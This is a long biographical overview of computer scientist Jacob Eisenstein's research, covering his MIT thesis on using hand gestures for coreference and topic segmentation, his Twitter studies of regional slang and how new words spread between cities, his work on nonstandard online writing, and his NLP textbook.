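# Jacob Eisenstein: career and research from MIT and Georgia Tech to Google DeepMind

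## Education and doctoral research on hand gesture at MIT

Jacob Eisenstein is an American computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which builds computer systems to analyse or produce human language. He completed his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2008. He then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon University, according to ACL Wiki's *User:Jacobeisenstein* page. He joined Georgia Tech's faculty in 2012, according to the author biography on AbeBooks' *Jacob Eisenstein* page, and moved to Google in July 2019.

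Natural language processing covers tasks such as translating a text, answering a question about it, or working out who "she" is in a sentence. When Eisenstein was a student, most researchers in the field approached these tasks statistically. They took text or speech in which people had marked the right answers, represented each case as a list of measurable features, and used an algorithm to find the feature weights that best reproduced those answers. But some quantities that matter never appear in the data. For example, speakers don't announce the topic of each sentence, though it affects their choice of words. A statistical model can include such a quantity as a latent variable, which it infers from the rest of the data. The most important latent variable in Eisenstein's doctoral work represents whether a hand movement is meaningful.

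Eisenstein came to computer science from philosophy. In the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis, *Gesture in Automatic Discourse Processing* (2008), he thanks the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith for advising an earlier thesis, and Angel Puerta for believing that a 19-year-old philosophy student was capable of research in computer science. Puerta worked on software for designing user interfaces. DBLP's *Jacob Eisenstein* page lists six publications by the two of them between 1999 and 2002, most of them on "model-based" design, in which a designer describes the users and their tasks and software derives the screens and controls from this. Some of this work dealt with interfaces for mobile computers. The first gesture paper on the list, from 2003, is about making gesture recognition independent of the input device, and from 2004 Eisenstein was publishing on the gestures people make while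 they talk.

### Comparing gestures instead of decoding them

Regina Barzilay and Randall Davis, both of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, supervised the thesis. In it, Eisenstein investigated whether a computer can understand speech better if it also has video of the speaker's hands. People rely heavily on gestures when explaining a shape or a mechanism, so the video should help. But gestures are hard for a computer to interpret because most have no fixed meaning, two speakers may show the same idea in different ways, and many hand movements, such as adjusting one's glasses, are unrelated to the conversation.

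Earlier computational work had mostly looked at what individual gestures contributed. In 2004, for example, Chen, Liu, Harper and Shriberg used hand movements to help find sentence boundaries, a role for gesture that Eisenstein compares to visual punctuation. He gave up on decoding single gestures and hypothesized that the relation between two gestures could be informative even when neither makes sense alone.

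In one example from his recordings, a speaker says "this thing" while the left hand stays still and the right hand moves up and to the left. About 30 seconds later the speaker says "it", and the right hand follows almost the same path. The repetition suggests that "it" refers to the same thing, even though neither path shows what that thing is. A program with only the words might well miss this, since a pronoun in text usually refers to something recent or prominent.

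The idea draws on psychology, where David McNeill had used the word "catchments" for gestural themes that recur whenever a speaker returns to the same idea, and had documented them by closely studying particular examples. Eisenstein wanted to know whether a program could find such repetitions by itself and use them to make correct predictions about recordings it had not been trained on.

No existing video collection suited this purpose, so he and his colleagues recorded their own. Fifteen pairs of university students and staff took part. In each pair, one person learned about something, usually by watching a simulation of a device such as a piston, a latch box or a pinball machine. That person then had three minutes to explain it to the other, who would later take a quiz. Speakers had a printed diagram to point at for some explanations and no visual aid for others.

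### Learning which movements to ignore

The first test was coreference resolution, the task of deciding whether two phrases, such as "this thing" and "it", refer to the same entity. For each pair of noun phrases, the system used the usual clues from the words: whether the phrases matched, how far apart they were, and whether one was a pronoun. It also used the video to measure how similar the hand movements were during the two phrases, including the distance between the average hand positions and how well the two paths lined up once the program stretched or compressed them in time.

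However, speakers can make similar movements while talking about unrelated things. In an example from the thesis, a speaker does this when she scratches her right elbow twice in almost the same way. A good system would compare only the movements that carry meaning, but nobody had labelled which ones did, and doing so would have been slow and expensive. Eisenstein's solution, conditional modality fusion, treats the missing label as a latent variable.

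Let *y* be +1 if the two phrases corefer and −1 if they do not. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the latent variables, one for each phrase, with the value +1 if the accompanying movement is meaningful and −1 if it is not. The model gives every combination of these values a score:

- If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both +1, the score is *y*(*W* + *G*) + *h*₁*S*₁ + *h*₂*S*₂.
- Otherwise, the score is *yW′* + *h*₁*S*₁ + *h*₂*S*₂.

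Here *W* and *W′* are weighted sums of the clues from the words, and *G* is a weighted sum of the gesture similarities. *S*₁ and *S*₂ add up the evidence that each movement is meaningful, such as the hand's speed and its distance from its resting position. They also include the type of phrase, because psychologists had found that people gesture more informatively when their words are ambiguous. Gesture similarity affects the answer only when both movements count as meaningful. To get a probability for each value of *y*, the model takes the exponential of each score, adds these up over the four settings of *h*₁ and *h*₂, and divides by the total for both values of *y*.

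The training data give the correct values of *y* but not of *h*₁ or *h*₂, though the model can still learn about them. Suppose two phrases corefer, the words are neutral (*W* = *W′* = 0), and the hands moved so differently that *G* = −2. A model that always counted gesture would give the correct answer a probability of about 0.02. With the latent variables undecided (*S*₁ = *S*₂ = 0), the probability is 0.23, and it rises to 0.5 if the model treats one of the movements as certainly meaningless. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers as probable as possible, so this pair makes the model less likely to treat movements of that kind as meaningful. A pair in which gesture similarity favors the correct answer has the opposite effect.

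Eisenstein tested the method on 16 videos containing 1,137 noun phrases. The videos showed nine speakers, all of whom had a diagram. He trained the system on 15 videos and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each video. He measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen coreferring pair of noun phrases above a randomly chosen pair that does not corefer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

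| System | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Gesture only | .6732 |
| Words only | .7945 |
| Words with gesture simply added | .8109 |
| Latent variables, same word weights throughout (*W′* = *W*) | .8084 |
| Latent variables, two sets of word weights | .8226 |

Gesture alone did much better than chance, and adding it to the words gave a small but statistically significant improvement. The best system did significantly better than simply adding gesture to the words, beating that approach on 14 of the 16 videos.

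It is less clear whether that last gain comes from ignoring meaningless movements. The version that only switches gesture on and off scored no better than simple addition. The winning version also changes how it weighs the words, on the theory that people speak differently when they communicate partly with their hands. When Eisenstein removed the gesture similarities from this version, it still scored .8054, about a point above the ordinary words-only system. Gesture similarity added about 1.7 points in the winning system and 1.6 points under simple addition. Eisenstein credits his method with a 73% increase in the power of the gesture features, but on these figures most of the increase seems to come from treating the words more flexibly. The winning system's advantage over words alone also narrowed when he grouped all the phrases in a recording by what they refer to, which is the output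 most applications would need. With the better of two grouping methods, it scored 56.0 on a standard measure, compared with 55.2 for words alone.

Better evidence that the latent variables capture something real comes from a task the model was not trained on. Eisenstein used the trained model to pick out the most meaningful gestures in a video and made "comic books" from them, with still frames above the transcript. On six videos, the model's choices agreed with human choices better than those of three simpler methods. It scored .404 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, against .290 for the best alternative, which grouped frames by body pose. In *Gesture Salience as a Hidden Variable for Coreference Resolution and Keyframe Extraction*, Eisenstein, Barzilay and Davis (2008) take this as a sign that the model's estimates agree with human intuition about which gestures matter.

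### Finding changes of topic

The second half of the thesis moves from pairs of gestures to whole conversations, and to recordings in which the speaker had no diagram. The task is topic segmentation, which means finding the points where a speaker changes subject. Programs can do this from a transcript by tracking the vocabulary. Someone describing the wheel of a machine keeps using the same few words, so when many new words appear together, the subject has probably changed.

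Eisenstein built a gestural counterpart to vocabulary. Software found small patches of the video with a lot of movement, described each by its position and changes in brightness, and grouped similar patches into "codewords". A codeword has no meaning of its own, and might correspond to a light object moving upwards against a dark background. The model then searched for the division of the conversation in which each segment used its own compact set of words and codewords. It treats topic membership as a latent variable and doesn't need recordings with the boundaries already marked.

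Codewords are noisier than words, so the two should not count equally. The model estimates the probability of a given word in a segment as (*n* + α)/(*N* + *V*α), where *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the segment, *N* is the number of words in the segment and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. A large α moves every probability closer to 1/*V*, which makes the segments look alike and reduces the influence of the words on the result. Codewords have their own α, so Eisenstein could set the two values separately to control how much each source influenced the result.

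He tested this on 15 recordings with 102 segments. The error measure, Pk, is the probability that the system is wrong about whether two sentences a fixed distance apart belong to the same segment. Adding gesture reduced Pk from .382 to .332 with manual transcripts and from .462 to .388 with automatic speech recognition. The recogniser had a word error rate of 77%, yet its transcripts combined with gesture did almost as well as manual transcripts alone. Gesture alone scored .486, slightly worse than placing boundaries at random.

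When a second person marked the topics in six of the recordings, those markings differed from Eisenstein's by a Pk of .306. The system's .332 looks respectable by comparison, though it was told in advance how many segments to find. The benefit of adding gesture also depended on his model. When he gave the same codewords, along with manual transcripts, to two existing segmentation programs, TextSeg got slightly worse (.390 to .399) and the other barely changed (.463 to .459). Eisenstein suspects that TextSeg did worse because it treats words and gestures identically and so cannot allow for the extra noise in the gestures.

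### Do different speakers make the same gestures?

Both methods would work even if every speaker's gestures were entirely personal, as long as each speaker was consistent. Eisenstein therefore ran a separate analysis of 33 videos to measure how much speakers' gestures have in common. He assumed that each patch of movement came either from the speaker's own repertoire or from one available to anyone discussing the topic. A latent variable represented the source of each patch, and the model estimated the overall proportion from each source.

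The model assigned 12% of the gestural patches to the topic. Since a flexible model might find shared patterns that are not there, Eisenstein reran the analysis five times with shuffled topic labels. The average dropped to under 3%. The 95% intervals came close but did not overlap, at 10.3% to 13.6% with the true labels and 0 to 9.6% with shuffled ones. Eisenstein, Barzilay and Davis conclude in *Discourse Topic and Gestural Form* (2008) that even unstructured gesticulation can be interpreted across speakers.

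The 12% is hard to generalize to all human gesture. It may be too low, because brightness patterns partly reflect a speaker's clothing and skin tone, which makes each person's movements look more alike than they are. It may also be too high, because the researchers chose topics that would encourage concrete gestures, and people describing the same piston have an obvious reason to gesture similarly. Eisenstein leaves open whether speakers would share gestures when talking about their friends or politics.

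Eisenstein acknowledges that this work was far from a usable product. The hand tracker relied heavily on speakers' coloured gloves. Both video methods needed a fixed camera and a scene where only the speaker moved, which ruled out most existing footage. The topic experiments used only 7,458 words, compared with two million in a standard collection of broadcast news. The participants only talked and gestured, whereas a real lecturer also paces, changes slides and drinks coffee, which would make it harder to pick out the relevant movements.

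The thesis won MIT's George M. Sprowls Award for the best doctoral theses in computer science. MIT News' *Electrical Engineering & Computer Science awards* of June 2009 lists Eisenstein as one of four winners and gives his location as Champaign, Illinois. The move there was already a possibility before he finished at MIT. In *Upcoming talk at the AIIS seminar (this Thursday)*, Klementiev (2008) introduced him to University of Illinois researchers in March 2008 and said he had been offered a Beckman postdoctoral fellowship.

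## Regional slang on Twitter and how new words spread

After his doctorate, Eisenstein turned from gestures to informal writing. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Illinois in June 2009 and had moved to Carnegie Mellon by October 2010. That month he presented a paper on regional slang with three Carnegie Mellon colleagues, Brendan O'Connor, then a graduate student, and the professors Noah Smith and Eric Xing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Finds Regional Dialects Are Alive and Well on Twitter* (2011) describes him that January as a postdoctoral fellow in the Machine Learning Department. With O'Connor, Smith and Xing, he began two studies in computational sociolinguistics, which uses computation to study how language varies with place, social group and situation.

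### Finding dialect words without choosing them in advance

Dialect researchers had traditionally started from words they already knew. For a 1949 study of the eastern United States, Hans Kurath interviewed people and mapped pairs of words with the same meaning, such as "stoop" and "porch". Later researchers had better statistics, but an expert still had to choose the pairs and could easily miss a regional word. Interviews were also slow. The *Dictionary of American Regional English* relied on interviews from 1965 to 1970, and its final volume was still incomplete in 2010.

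Twitter users wrote short public messages, often in a conversational style, and some attached their GPS coordinates. But searching these messages for known dialect words would have revealed little. In *Identifying regional dialects in online social media*, Eisenstein (2014) found only 535 examples of "yinz", a Pittsburgh word for "you", in 114 million messages. "Yall" was far more common, but people used it in many parts of the country.

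In *A Latent Variable Model for Geographic Lexical Variation* (2010), Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues built a model that looks for regional words and the regions themselves at the same time. Their data contained 380,000 messages that about 9,500 people posted during one week in March 2010. They left out accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which often belong to celebrities or marketers, and messages with web links, which often come from automated accounts.

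The main difficulty is that people's words depend on their subject as well as on where they live. The geographic topic model handles this with latent variables, as in Eisenstein's thesis, but here they represent topics and regions. It assumes that each person's messages came about in the following way:

1. Each topic has a base vocabulary, with a weight for every word. In a topic of casual chat, for example, "lol" has a high weight.
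2. Each region has its own version of every topic, which differs from the base by a small random change to each weight. The probability of a word is then exp(*m* + *d*)/*Z*, where *m* is its base weight, *d* is the regional change, and *Z* is the total that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Each author belongs to one hidden region. The author's location follows a bell-shaped distribution around the center of that region.
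4. For each word in a message, the author draws a topic and then draws a word from the region's version of that topic.

This account of how people write is unrealistic, but an algorithm can work backwards from it to search for the topics, regions and memberships that make the real words and locations most probable. Because small values of *d* are more probable under the model, a regional vocabulary differs from the base only when there is enough evidence.

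In the results, "koo", meaning "cool", stood out in Northern California's version of a topic full of emoticons, while "coo", with the same meaning, stood out in the Los Angeles version. Such differences help to locate an author. For example, if "koo" were five times as probable in the Northern California version as in the Los Angeles one, and an author were equally likely to come from either region, one "koo" would raise the probability of Northern California from 50% to 83%, and a second would raise it to 96%.

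The researchers fitted the model to 60% of the Twitter users, used another 20% to tune it, and predicted the locations of the rest from their words alone.

| Method | Median error (km) | Mean error (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic topic model | 494 | 900 |
| Same model with only one topic | 644 | 947 |
| Text regression | 712 | 948 |
| Always guessing the average location | 1,018 | 1,148 |

Text regression gives each word a fixed effect on the predicted latitude and longitude, so uninformative words pull the prediction towards the middle of the map. The one-topic version is a closer comparison because it uses the same code, and it suggests that separating topics from regions helps. But the mean improved much less than the median, because the model still placed many people very far from home. It named the right state for 24% of users, while always guessing the most common state would have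 been right for 27%. It did better at choosing between four broad parts of the country, with 58% correct, compared with 37% for always guessing the most common one. The researchers note that they had not trained it for either task.

Location error is also an imperfect measure of dialect. Many of the model's most regional words were the names of places, athletes and sports teams, and someone who often mentions Oakland probably lives near it, whatever their dialect. The slang lists are more relevant, but Eisenstein and colleagues call their findings on single words "merely suggestive" and say firm claims would need a more rigorous analysis. For "hella", meaning "very", they cite earlier research linking it to Northern California. The lists came from a single run of the model on an early version of the data, which still contained some automated accounts, including one from a Boston-area radio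 station. The researchers removed these accounts before measuring the location errors, but this barely changed the numbers.

### Following words from city to city

One week of messages cannot show whether a local word will spread, so the group collected messages over several years. In October 2012, after Eisenstein had moved to Georgia Tech, he, O'Connor and colleagues posted their first results in *Mapping the geographical diffusion of new words*, which used about 44 million messages. The final version, *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media*, appeared in November 2014 and used 107 million messages from 2.7 million accounts. It tracks 2,603 words across the 200 largest metropolitan areas in the United States over 165 weeks.

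Some words on Twitter spread in ways that did not fit linguists' existing theories very well. In the wave model, words spread gradually outwards from where they began. In the gravity model, they travel most easily between cities that are large and close together. "Af" (short for "as fuck", meaning "very"), for example, jumped from Southern California to the area around Atlanta. "Ctfu", which expresses laughter, spread from Cleveland to Pennsylvania and the mid-Atlantic coast, but took much longer to catch on in Detroit and Chicago.

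To look for a pattern across all the words, the researchers needed to know when a word was gaining ground in a particular city. For one word in one city in one week, let *c* be the number of people who use the word and *s* the number who post anything. The model assumes that

*c* ~ Binomial(*s*, logistic(*ν* + *μ* + *η*)),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. Each part deals with a different problem:

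- The binomial distribution allows for chance. One user among 50 people and 100 users among 5,000 are both 2%, but the first is much weaker evidence that the word is popular.
- *ν* is the word's popularity across the whole country that week. Without it, a word that was growing everywhere would seem to be spreading between every pair of cities.
- *μ* is how talkative the city's users are that week. People who post more have more chances to use any given word, and the share of messages that Twitter supplied to researchers also changed over time.
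- *η* is what remains, the word's popularity in that city after these corrections.

For example, "ion" (a spelling of "I don't") became more frequent in Memphis during the study, but its *η* there fell because the word was also becoming more popular in the rest of the country.

A second equation connects the cities. For a given word, its local popularity in city *r* in week *t* follows

*η*(*r*, *t*) ~ Normal(Σ *a*(*q*, *r*) × *η*(*q*, *t* − 1), *σ*²).

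The sum runs over all 200 cities *q*, including *r*. The coefficient *a*(*q*, *r*) measures how well a word's popularity in *q* predicts its later popularity in *r*, after accounting for the other cities. *a*(*r*, *r*) covers the tendency of a word to stay popular where it already is, so that this persistence isn't attributed to other cities. The variance *σ*² allows for changes that no city's past explains. All the words share the same *a* coefficients, which provides far more data for estimating each one but assumes that every kind of word spreads between cities in the same pattern. In practice, the researchers estimated these coefficients using an average over the previous ten weeks instead of a single week.

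Since nobody can observe *η*, the researchers drew 100 plausible histories for it and estimated the coefficients separately for each. They counted a link from one city to another only if its coefficient was reliably above zero, which left 510 of the 39,800 possible links.

### Distance, population and race

The researchers then compared the linked pairs of cities with random unlinked pairs, chosen so that each city appeared about equally often in both groups. Linked cities were 919 km apart on average, compared with 1,940 km for unlinked ones. Their populations were also more similar. The African American share differed by 6.2 percentage points in linked pairs and 14.7 in unlinked pairs, and the Hispanic share differed by 10.1 and 20.2 points.

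Neighboring cities often have similar populations, so part of this resemblance could simply reflect distance. A logistic regression, which predicts whether a pair is linked from several characteristics at once, can help to separate the two. These are the coefficients from the 2012 version, which covered 1,818 words over 86 weeks:

| Characteristic of the pair | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Distance | −0.870 |
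| Difference in African American share | −0.693 |
| Product of the two populations | 0.393 |
| Difference in White share | −0.214 |
| Difference in urban share | −0.170 |
| Difference in Hispanic share | −0.140 |
| Difference in income | 0.046 (not significant) |
| Difference in share of renters | −0.031 (not significant) |

The researchers put all the characteristics on a common scale, so the coefficients are comparable. Increasing the difference in African American share by one standard deviation halves the odds of a link, since e^(−0.693) is about 0.5. The same increase in distance cuts the odds by 58%.

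In the published version, the difference in African American share replaced distance as the strongest predictor. The Hispanic share also became much more important, coming a close second according to Pacific Standard's *Geography, Race, and LOLs*, and income now mattered too. The new data may explain some of this, but the researchers had also dropped the White share from the regression because it was so closely related to the African American share, and removing one of two overlapping predictors tends to strengthen the other. The finding that racial similarity matters therefore looks more secure than the exact ranking of the predictors.

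Tests on pairs held out from the regression also support it. Distance and population, the two ingredients of the gravity model, gave 67.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the demographic characteristics raised accuracy to 74.4%, and removing distance from the full set lowered it only to 73.1%. Some linked cities were far apart, such as Washington and New Orleans, which both have large African American populations, and Los Angeles and Miami, which both have large Hispanic ones.

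The results on which cities lead changed more between the two versions. Larger cities tended to influence smaller ones in both. In the 2012 version, a higher African American share of the population also predicted which city in a pair would lead. In the published data, the average share was almost the same in the sending and receiving cities, and the researchers instead report that cities with wealthier and younger populations tend to lead.

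### Does one city really influence another?

Twitter users are not typical of their cities. Eisenstein cites a 2013 survey in which 29% of Black internet users in the United States were on Twitter, compared with 16% of White ones, and use was much higher among the young. Only 1–2% of the messages in his data came with coordinates, and people who share their location may be unusual in other ways. In the 2012 version, the researchers tried to correct for some of this by weighting census figures towards the postal areas where their users posted most often, which raised the African American share for Atlanta from 32% to 40%. But the weighting assumes that users resemble their neighbors, and it does not correct for age.

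A related problem is that census figures describe places rather than the individual people who choose which words to use. The link between Washington and New Orleans does not show that African American users carried words from one city to the other, or even that they were the ones using them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure differences within cities, and suggest studying smaller communities or individuals. They also argue that using metropolitan areas makes the result more surprising, because each area is geographically compact but demographically very mixed, which should make distance appear more important than race.

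The links may not represent influence. The coefficients show that a word's popularity in one city helps to predict its popularity in another, which could happen without any contact between them. Suppose a song makes a word popular in Washington and, a few weeks later, in New Orleans. The model could produce a link from Washington to New Orleans even if nobody in either city had read a message from the other. *ν* would remove the song's effect only to the extent that it was nationwide. The regression has the same limitation, since cities with similar populations may share musical tastes, family ties or much else that the census does not record.

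The published article often describes the spread of words as transmission, but in the discussion the researchers say it is unclear whether people in distant, demographically similar cities are likely to be connected on social networks. They suggest checking this against records of who replies to whom, which they did not have. This remained a weakness of the wider field. *Social Networks of Lexical Innovation*, a 2021 study of new words on Twitter, notes that most earlier empirical work had relied on how often people used a word rather than the networks through which it spread.

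Other research supports the importance of race but suggests a different history behind it. Zwicky (2015), in *Variation in AAVE*, quotes a study that mapped more than 30 nonstandard spellings associated with African American English on Twitter. Their regions followed the routes of the Great Migration, in which six million African Americans left the rural South for cities elsewhere, and did not match the traditional dialect map. Some cities may therefore share spellings because families brought the same pronunciations to them decades before Twitter existed. The study concerns where people use certain spellings, not the order in which cities adopt them, so it does not replicate Eisenstein's result.

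### Is online writing becoming uniform?

From the start, Eisenstein doubted that a national network like Twitter would make everyone write the same way. He told Carnegie Mellon University in 2011 that people's online social circles are often local, and that many use the internet to find others like themselves. He wondered whether "suttin", a spelling of "something" then common in New York, would stay there or spread.

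In his later data, the emoticon "-_-" was mostly confined to large coastal cities in 2010 but was in use almost everywhere by 2012, and "af" also became widespread. But several words associated with New York, including "deadass" and "odee" (both meaning roughly "very"), had not gained much popularity elsewhere. In *Sociolinguistic Variation in Online Social Media* (2015), Eisenstein rejects the idea that social media has a single dialect of its own and points to differences by geography and ethnicity.

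This is good evidence that regional differences survived on Twitter, but not that they held steady. Testing that would require measuring the overall difference between cities' vocabularies each year, counting local words that disappear or go national as well as new ones that emerge. The diffusion study was not designed to do this. In its model, *ν* accounts for each word's national growth before the model estimates links, and the word list for the 2012 version favored terms that were briefly popular in a single area.

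## Teaching, students and the textbook at Georgia Tech

Eisenstein began teaching natural language processing at Georgia Tech in fall 2012, as an assistant professor in the School of Interactive Computing. In the biography for his MIT talk *Computational Sociolinguistics*, he lists a CAREER Award from the US National Science Foundation, membership in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's Young Investigator Program, and a visiting fellowship at the University of Edinburgh. He was still an assistant professor in February 2017, when he gave *Putting language in context* at Princeton. Georgia Tech later promoted him to associate professor with tenure.

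Eisenstein says on his website that the CAREER Award was for computational sociolinguistics and that he supervised six successful doctoral dissertations. One is Umashanthi Pavalanathan's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Stylistic Variation in Online Writing* (2018). In her acknowledgments, Pavalanathan thanks the members of the computational linguistics lab, including Yangfeng Ji, Yi Yang, Ian Stewart and Sandeep Soni.

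### Should software correct nonstandard writing?

Researchers had trained most language software on news articles, so it worked poorly on the informal writing that made Twitter useful for studying slang. In *What to do about bad language on the internet* (2013), Eisenstein cites a program that labelled parts of speech with 97% accuracy on the *Wall Street Journal* but 85% on Twitter. Another program, which finds the names of people, places and organizations, fell from 86% to 44% on a measure that combines precision and completeness.

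Researchers responded in two main ways. Normalization rewrites the text, turning "dats why" into "that's why" before other programs process it. Domain adaptation changes the programs instead, for example by training them on labelled tweets. Eisenstein had worked on both, but he thought both relied on mistaken ideas about why people write this way.

Twitter's 140-character limit was a common explanation for spellings like "bout", but it can't be the main reason for them. If people dropped letters to save space, the short forms should turn up mostly in messages close to the limit. Eisenstein checked five common shortenings in a million messages and found the opposite. Messages with "about" averaged 88.9 characters and those with "bout" 74.5, a much larger gap than the one letter saved. People could still have shortened words to fit the limit in a few messages, and the limit may have encouraged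 a habit of shortening. Ignorance of standard spelling is not a convincing explanation either. Eisenstein cites a study that found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who did and did not use nonstandard words in text messages.

He thinks many writers choose these forms for their social meaning. When the comedian Sarah Silverman writes "ya ur website suxx bro", she is playing the kind of person who ends sentences with "bro". Changing it to "brother" loses the joke and could suggest that she is talking to a sibling or a monk. The standard form is also hard to define. "Flvr" could become "flavor" or "flavour", and one widely used dataset corrects "ain" to "ain't" rather than "isn't". The same dataset leaves "imma" alone because replacements must be single words, so a program that does well on it may still produce text that other software can't handle.

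There is a good practical case for normalizing. It lets people use existing programs without labelling new data. Someone searching Twitter for earthquake reports may not care about the writer's persona, and a system can keep the original message alongside the corrected copy. Eisenstein accepts that software has to cope better with unusual spellings, and that research on normalization could help even if the final system never rewrites anything.

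Keeping a copy does not address his political objection, which is that software built for standard English favors it over the forms disempowered groups prefer. The choice of training data contributes to this. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection in the field, consists of news text from 1989, when minorities made up 7.5% of print journalists in the United States.

Domain adaptation is also difficult because Twitter contains many styles and they keep changing. Eisenstein measured these differences by counting the pairs of adjacent words in one sample that never occur in another. About 64% of the pairs in tweets from June 2011 were missing from the Penn Treebank, compared with 28% for two samples of tweets from the same month, so training on tweets should help a lot. He warns that the benefit will fade as the language changes, but his figures suggest it would fade slowly. Between samples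 one month apart, 24.4% of pairs were missing, and at longer gaps the figure never rose above 25.2%. Tweets from different times of day differed by about as much.

Eisenstein proposed using information about the writer to adapt the software more flexibly. In his MIT talk, he describes a later version of this idea, which adapts a system to the user's position in a social network. A word like "sick" may be praise in one circle and a complaint in another, and what a system learns from some members of a circle can help it interpret the others. He reports that this improved performance even for users with no labelled messages.

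### Changing style with the audience

If people choose nonstandard words for social reasons, the same person should write differently for different readers. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein tested this in a 2015 study in *American Speech*, using 114 million messages with location data from 2.77 million accounts. They made one list of words typical of a large metropolitan area, such as "jawn" in Philadelphia, and another of 94 nonstandard forms common across Twitter, such as "cuz" and "lol". For each message they sampled with a listed word, they drew another by the same author that had none, so differences between authors could not explain the results. This gave them 224,000 messages for the regional words and 188,000 for the general ones.

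The format of a message gave a clue to its audience. By default, a message that began with a username appeared only to people who followed both the sender and that user. A hashtag let strangers find a message by searching for its topic. The researchers compared both kinds with ordinary messages to all of the sender's followers, adjusting for the number of words. These are the changes in the odds of a nonstandard word, calculated from the coefficients that Pavalanathan reports:

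| Type of message | Regional words | General Twitter words |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with a username | +33% | +50% |
| Username elsewhere | +40% | +40% |
| Begins with a hashtag | −33% | −31% |
| Hashtag elsewhere | −4% | −7% |

If an ordinary message had a 50% chance of containing a regional word, a username at the start would raise the chance to 57%, and a hashtag there would lower it to 40%. Hashtags later in the message made little difference.

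Georgia Tech's *How Hashtags and @ Symbols Affect Language on Twitter* (2015) reports that the odds of a regional word rose by a further 9% when the message began with the username of someone in the same metropolitan area. Eisenstein uses this to explain why regional words had not spread everywhere. People use them mostly in messages that only a local audience will see, so others have less chance to pick them up.

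However, the odds of using a general Twitter word rose by about the same amount (10%), which suggests that something other than a shared region may be contributing. The researchers had to guess where recipients lived, and counted someone as local only if at least three people in the area had mentioned them and nobody elsewhere had. This rule excludes celebrities and favors people with small local circles, so the result could partly reflect differences in how people write to friends and to public figures.

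The study also did not control for topic. People may use hashtags more for political events than for their daily lives, and write more formally about politics whoever is reading. To address this, Shoemark, Kirby and Goldwater (2017), in *Topic and audience effects on distinctively Scottish vocabulary usage in Twitter data*, measured how often people chose the Scottish word from 50 sets of words with the same meaning, such as "fitba" and "football". They used a topic model to separate the effects of topic and audience, and found that both affected word choice. Among about 10,000 people who had tagged a location in Scotland, Scottish words became more common as the likely audience shrank, as Pavalanathan and Eisenstein would predict. The pattern was weaker and less consistent among a similar number who had used hashtags about the 2014 independence referendum, and Shoemark and colleagues could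 not find a clear reason.

Pavalanathan and Eisenstein also asked whether emoji were replacing older nonstandard forms. They took about 3,100 Twitter users who started using emoji between March 2014 and March 2015 and matched each with a similar user who did not. Emoticons such as ":)" fell from 0.40% to 0.12% of everything the emoji adopters wrote, but only to 0.31% for the other users. The adopters' share of standard words also rose slightly more, to 86.2% compared with 85.7% for the others. The researchers conclude that emoji compete with nonstandard spelling as well as with emoticons. The evidence on spelling is weaker, because a phone update that brought both emoji and stronger autocorrection could have the same effect.

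### From lecture notes to a textbook

Eisenstein's textbook, *Introduction to Natural Language Processing*, came out of his teaching. In *On Writing a Textbook on Natural Language Processing* (2021), he says he felt unprepared to teach many of the topics in his first course, so he wrote out notes and derivations in his own words. He also found it hard to concentrate on slide-based lectures and wanted to teach from a whiteboard. The only textbook he considered complete and current enough was Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, but it had less mathematics than he wanted for training future researchers. He tried assigning research papers, but students struggled because each paper used different terms and notation.

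An editor contacted Eisenstein in 2014 about writing a textbook, and he submitted a proposal in 2017, partly because he thought he could turn five years of notes into a book quickly. He kept hardly any of the original text. His notes were best on the subjects he already knew, so the hardest chapters were still to be written, and he could not rely on classroom discussion to fill gaps in the book's explanations. He attributes the project to "a combination of impostor syndrome and irrational optimism". MIT Press published the book in October 2019 and let him keep a free version online in exchange for a small part of his royalties.

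It has 19 chapters. After an introduction, they fall into four parts:

1. *Learning* explains how programs learn to classify text, starting with simple word counts and moving on to neural networks and learning without labelled examples.
2. *Sequences and trees* covers language models, which assign probabilities to text, and methods for finding the grammatical structure of sentences.
3. *Meaning* ranges from formal logic to representing words as lists of numbers. It also includes coreference resolution and topic segmentation, two of the tasks in his thesis.
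4. *Applications* deals with extracting information from text, machine translation and text generation.

In the preface to the free draft, *Natural Language Processing* (2018), Eisenstein says readers need multivariate calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics, and introductory courses on algorithms and the theory of computation. They need no linguistics beyond ideas such as nouns and verbs.

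Two ideas, learning and search, hold the book together. Many of its methods choose an analysis of a text by solving

*ŷ* = argmax over *y* of *θ* · *f*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the text, *y* is a possible analysis, *f*(*x*, *y*) is a list of the features they have together, and *θ* gives each feature a weight. Learning means finding good weights from data, and search means finding the analysis with the highest score.

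Search is difficult because a sentence may have an enormous number of possible analyses. A program that assigns one of 12 parts of speech to each word in a 20-word sentence has 12²⁰ possible answers, or about 4 × 10²¹. The Viterbi algorithm makes the search manageable when the score depends only on individual labels and pairs of neighboring ones. It goes through the sentence word by word and, for each label, keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in that label. This finds the best answer in roughly 20 × 12² = 2,880 steps.

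Linguistics helps determine what kind of analysis the program should look for. Eisenstein's example is a phrase from *Moby-Dick*, "huge globular pieces of the whale of the bigness of a human head". The pieces are the size of a head, but the phrase can also be read as saying that the whale is. The parts of speech are the same in both readings, so labelling them can't distinguish the two, but a tree can because it shows which words belong together. The book goes on to apply learning and search to trees.

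Eisenstein says the book works best in courses like his, and that teachers have told him the exercises are especially useful. He admits that the early chapters move too fast for students who are out of practice with mathematics, and that some readers find the word "introduction" in the title misleading. He also never made the full set of slides that his editor thought would lead more teachers to adopt the book.

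### What pretrained models changed

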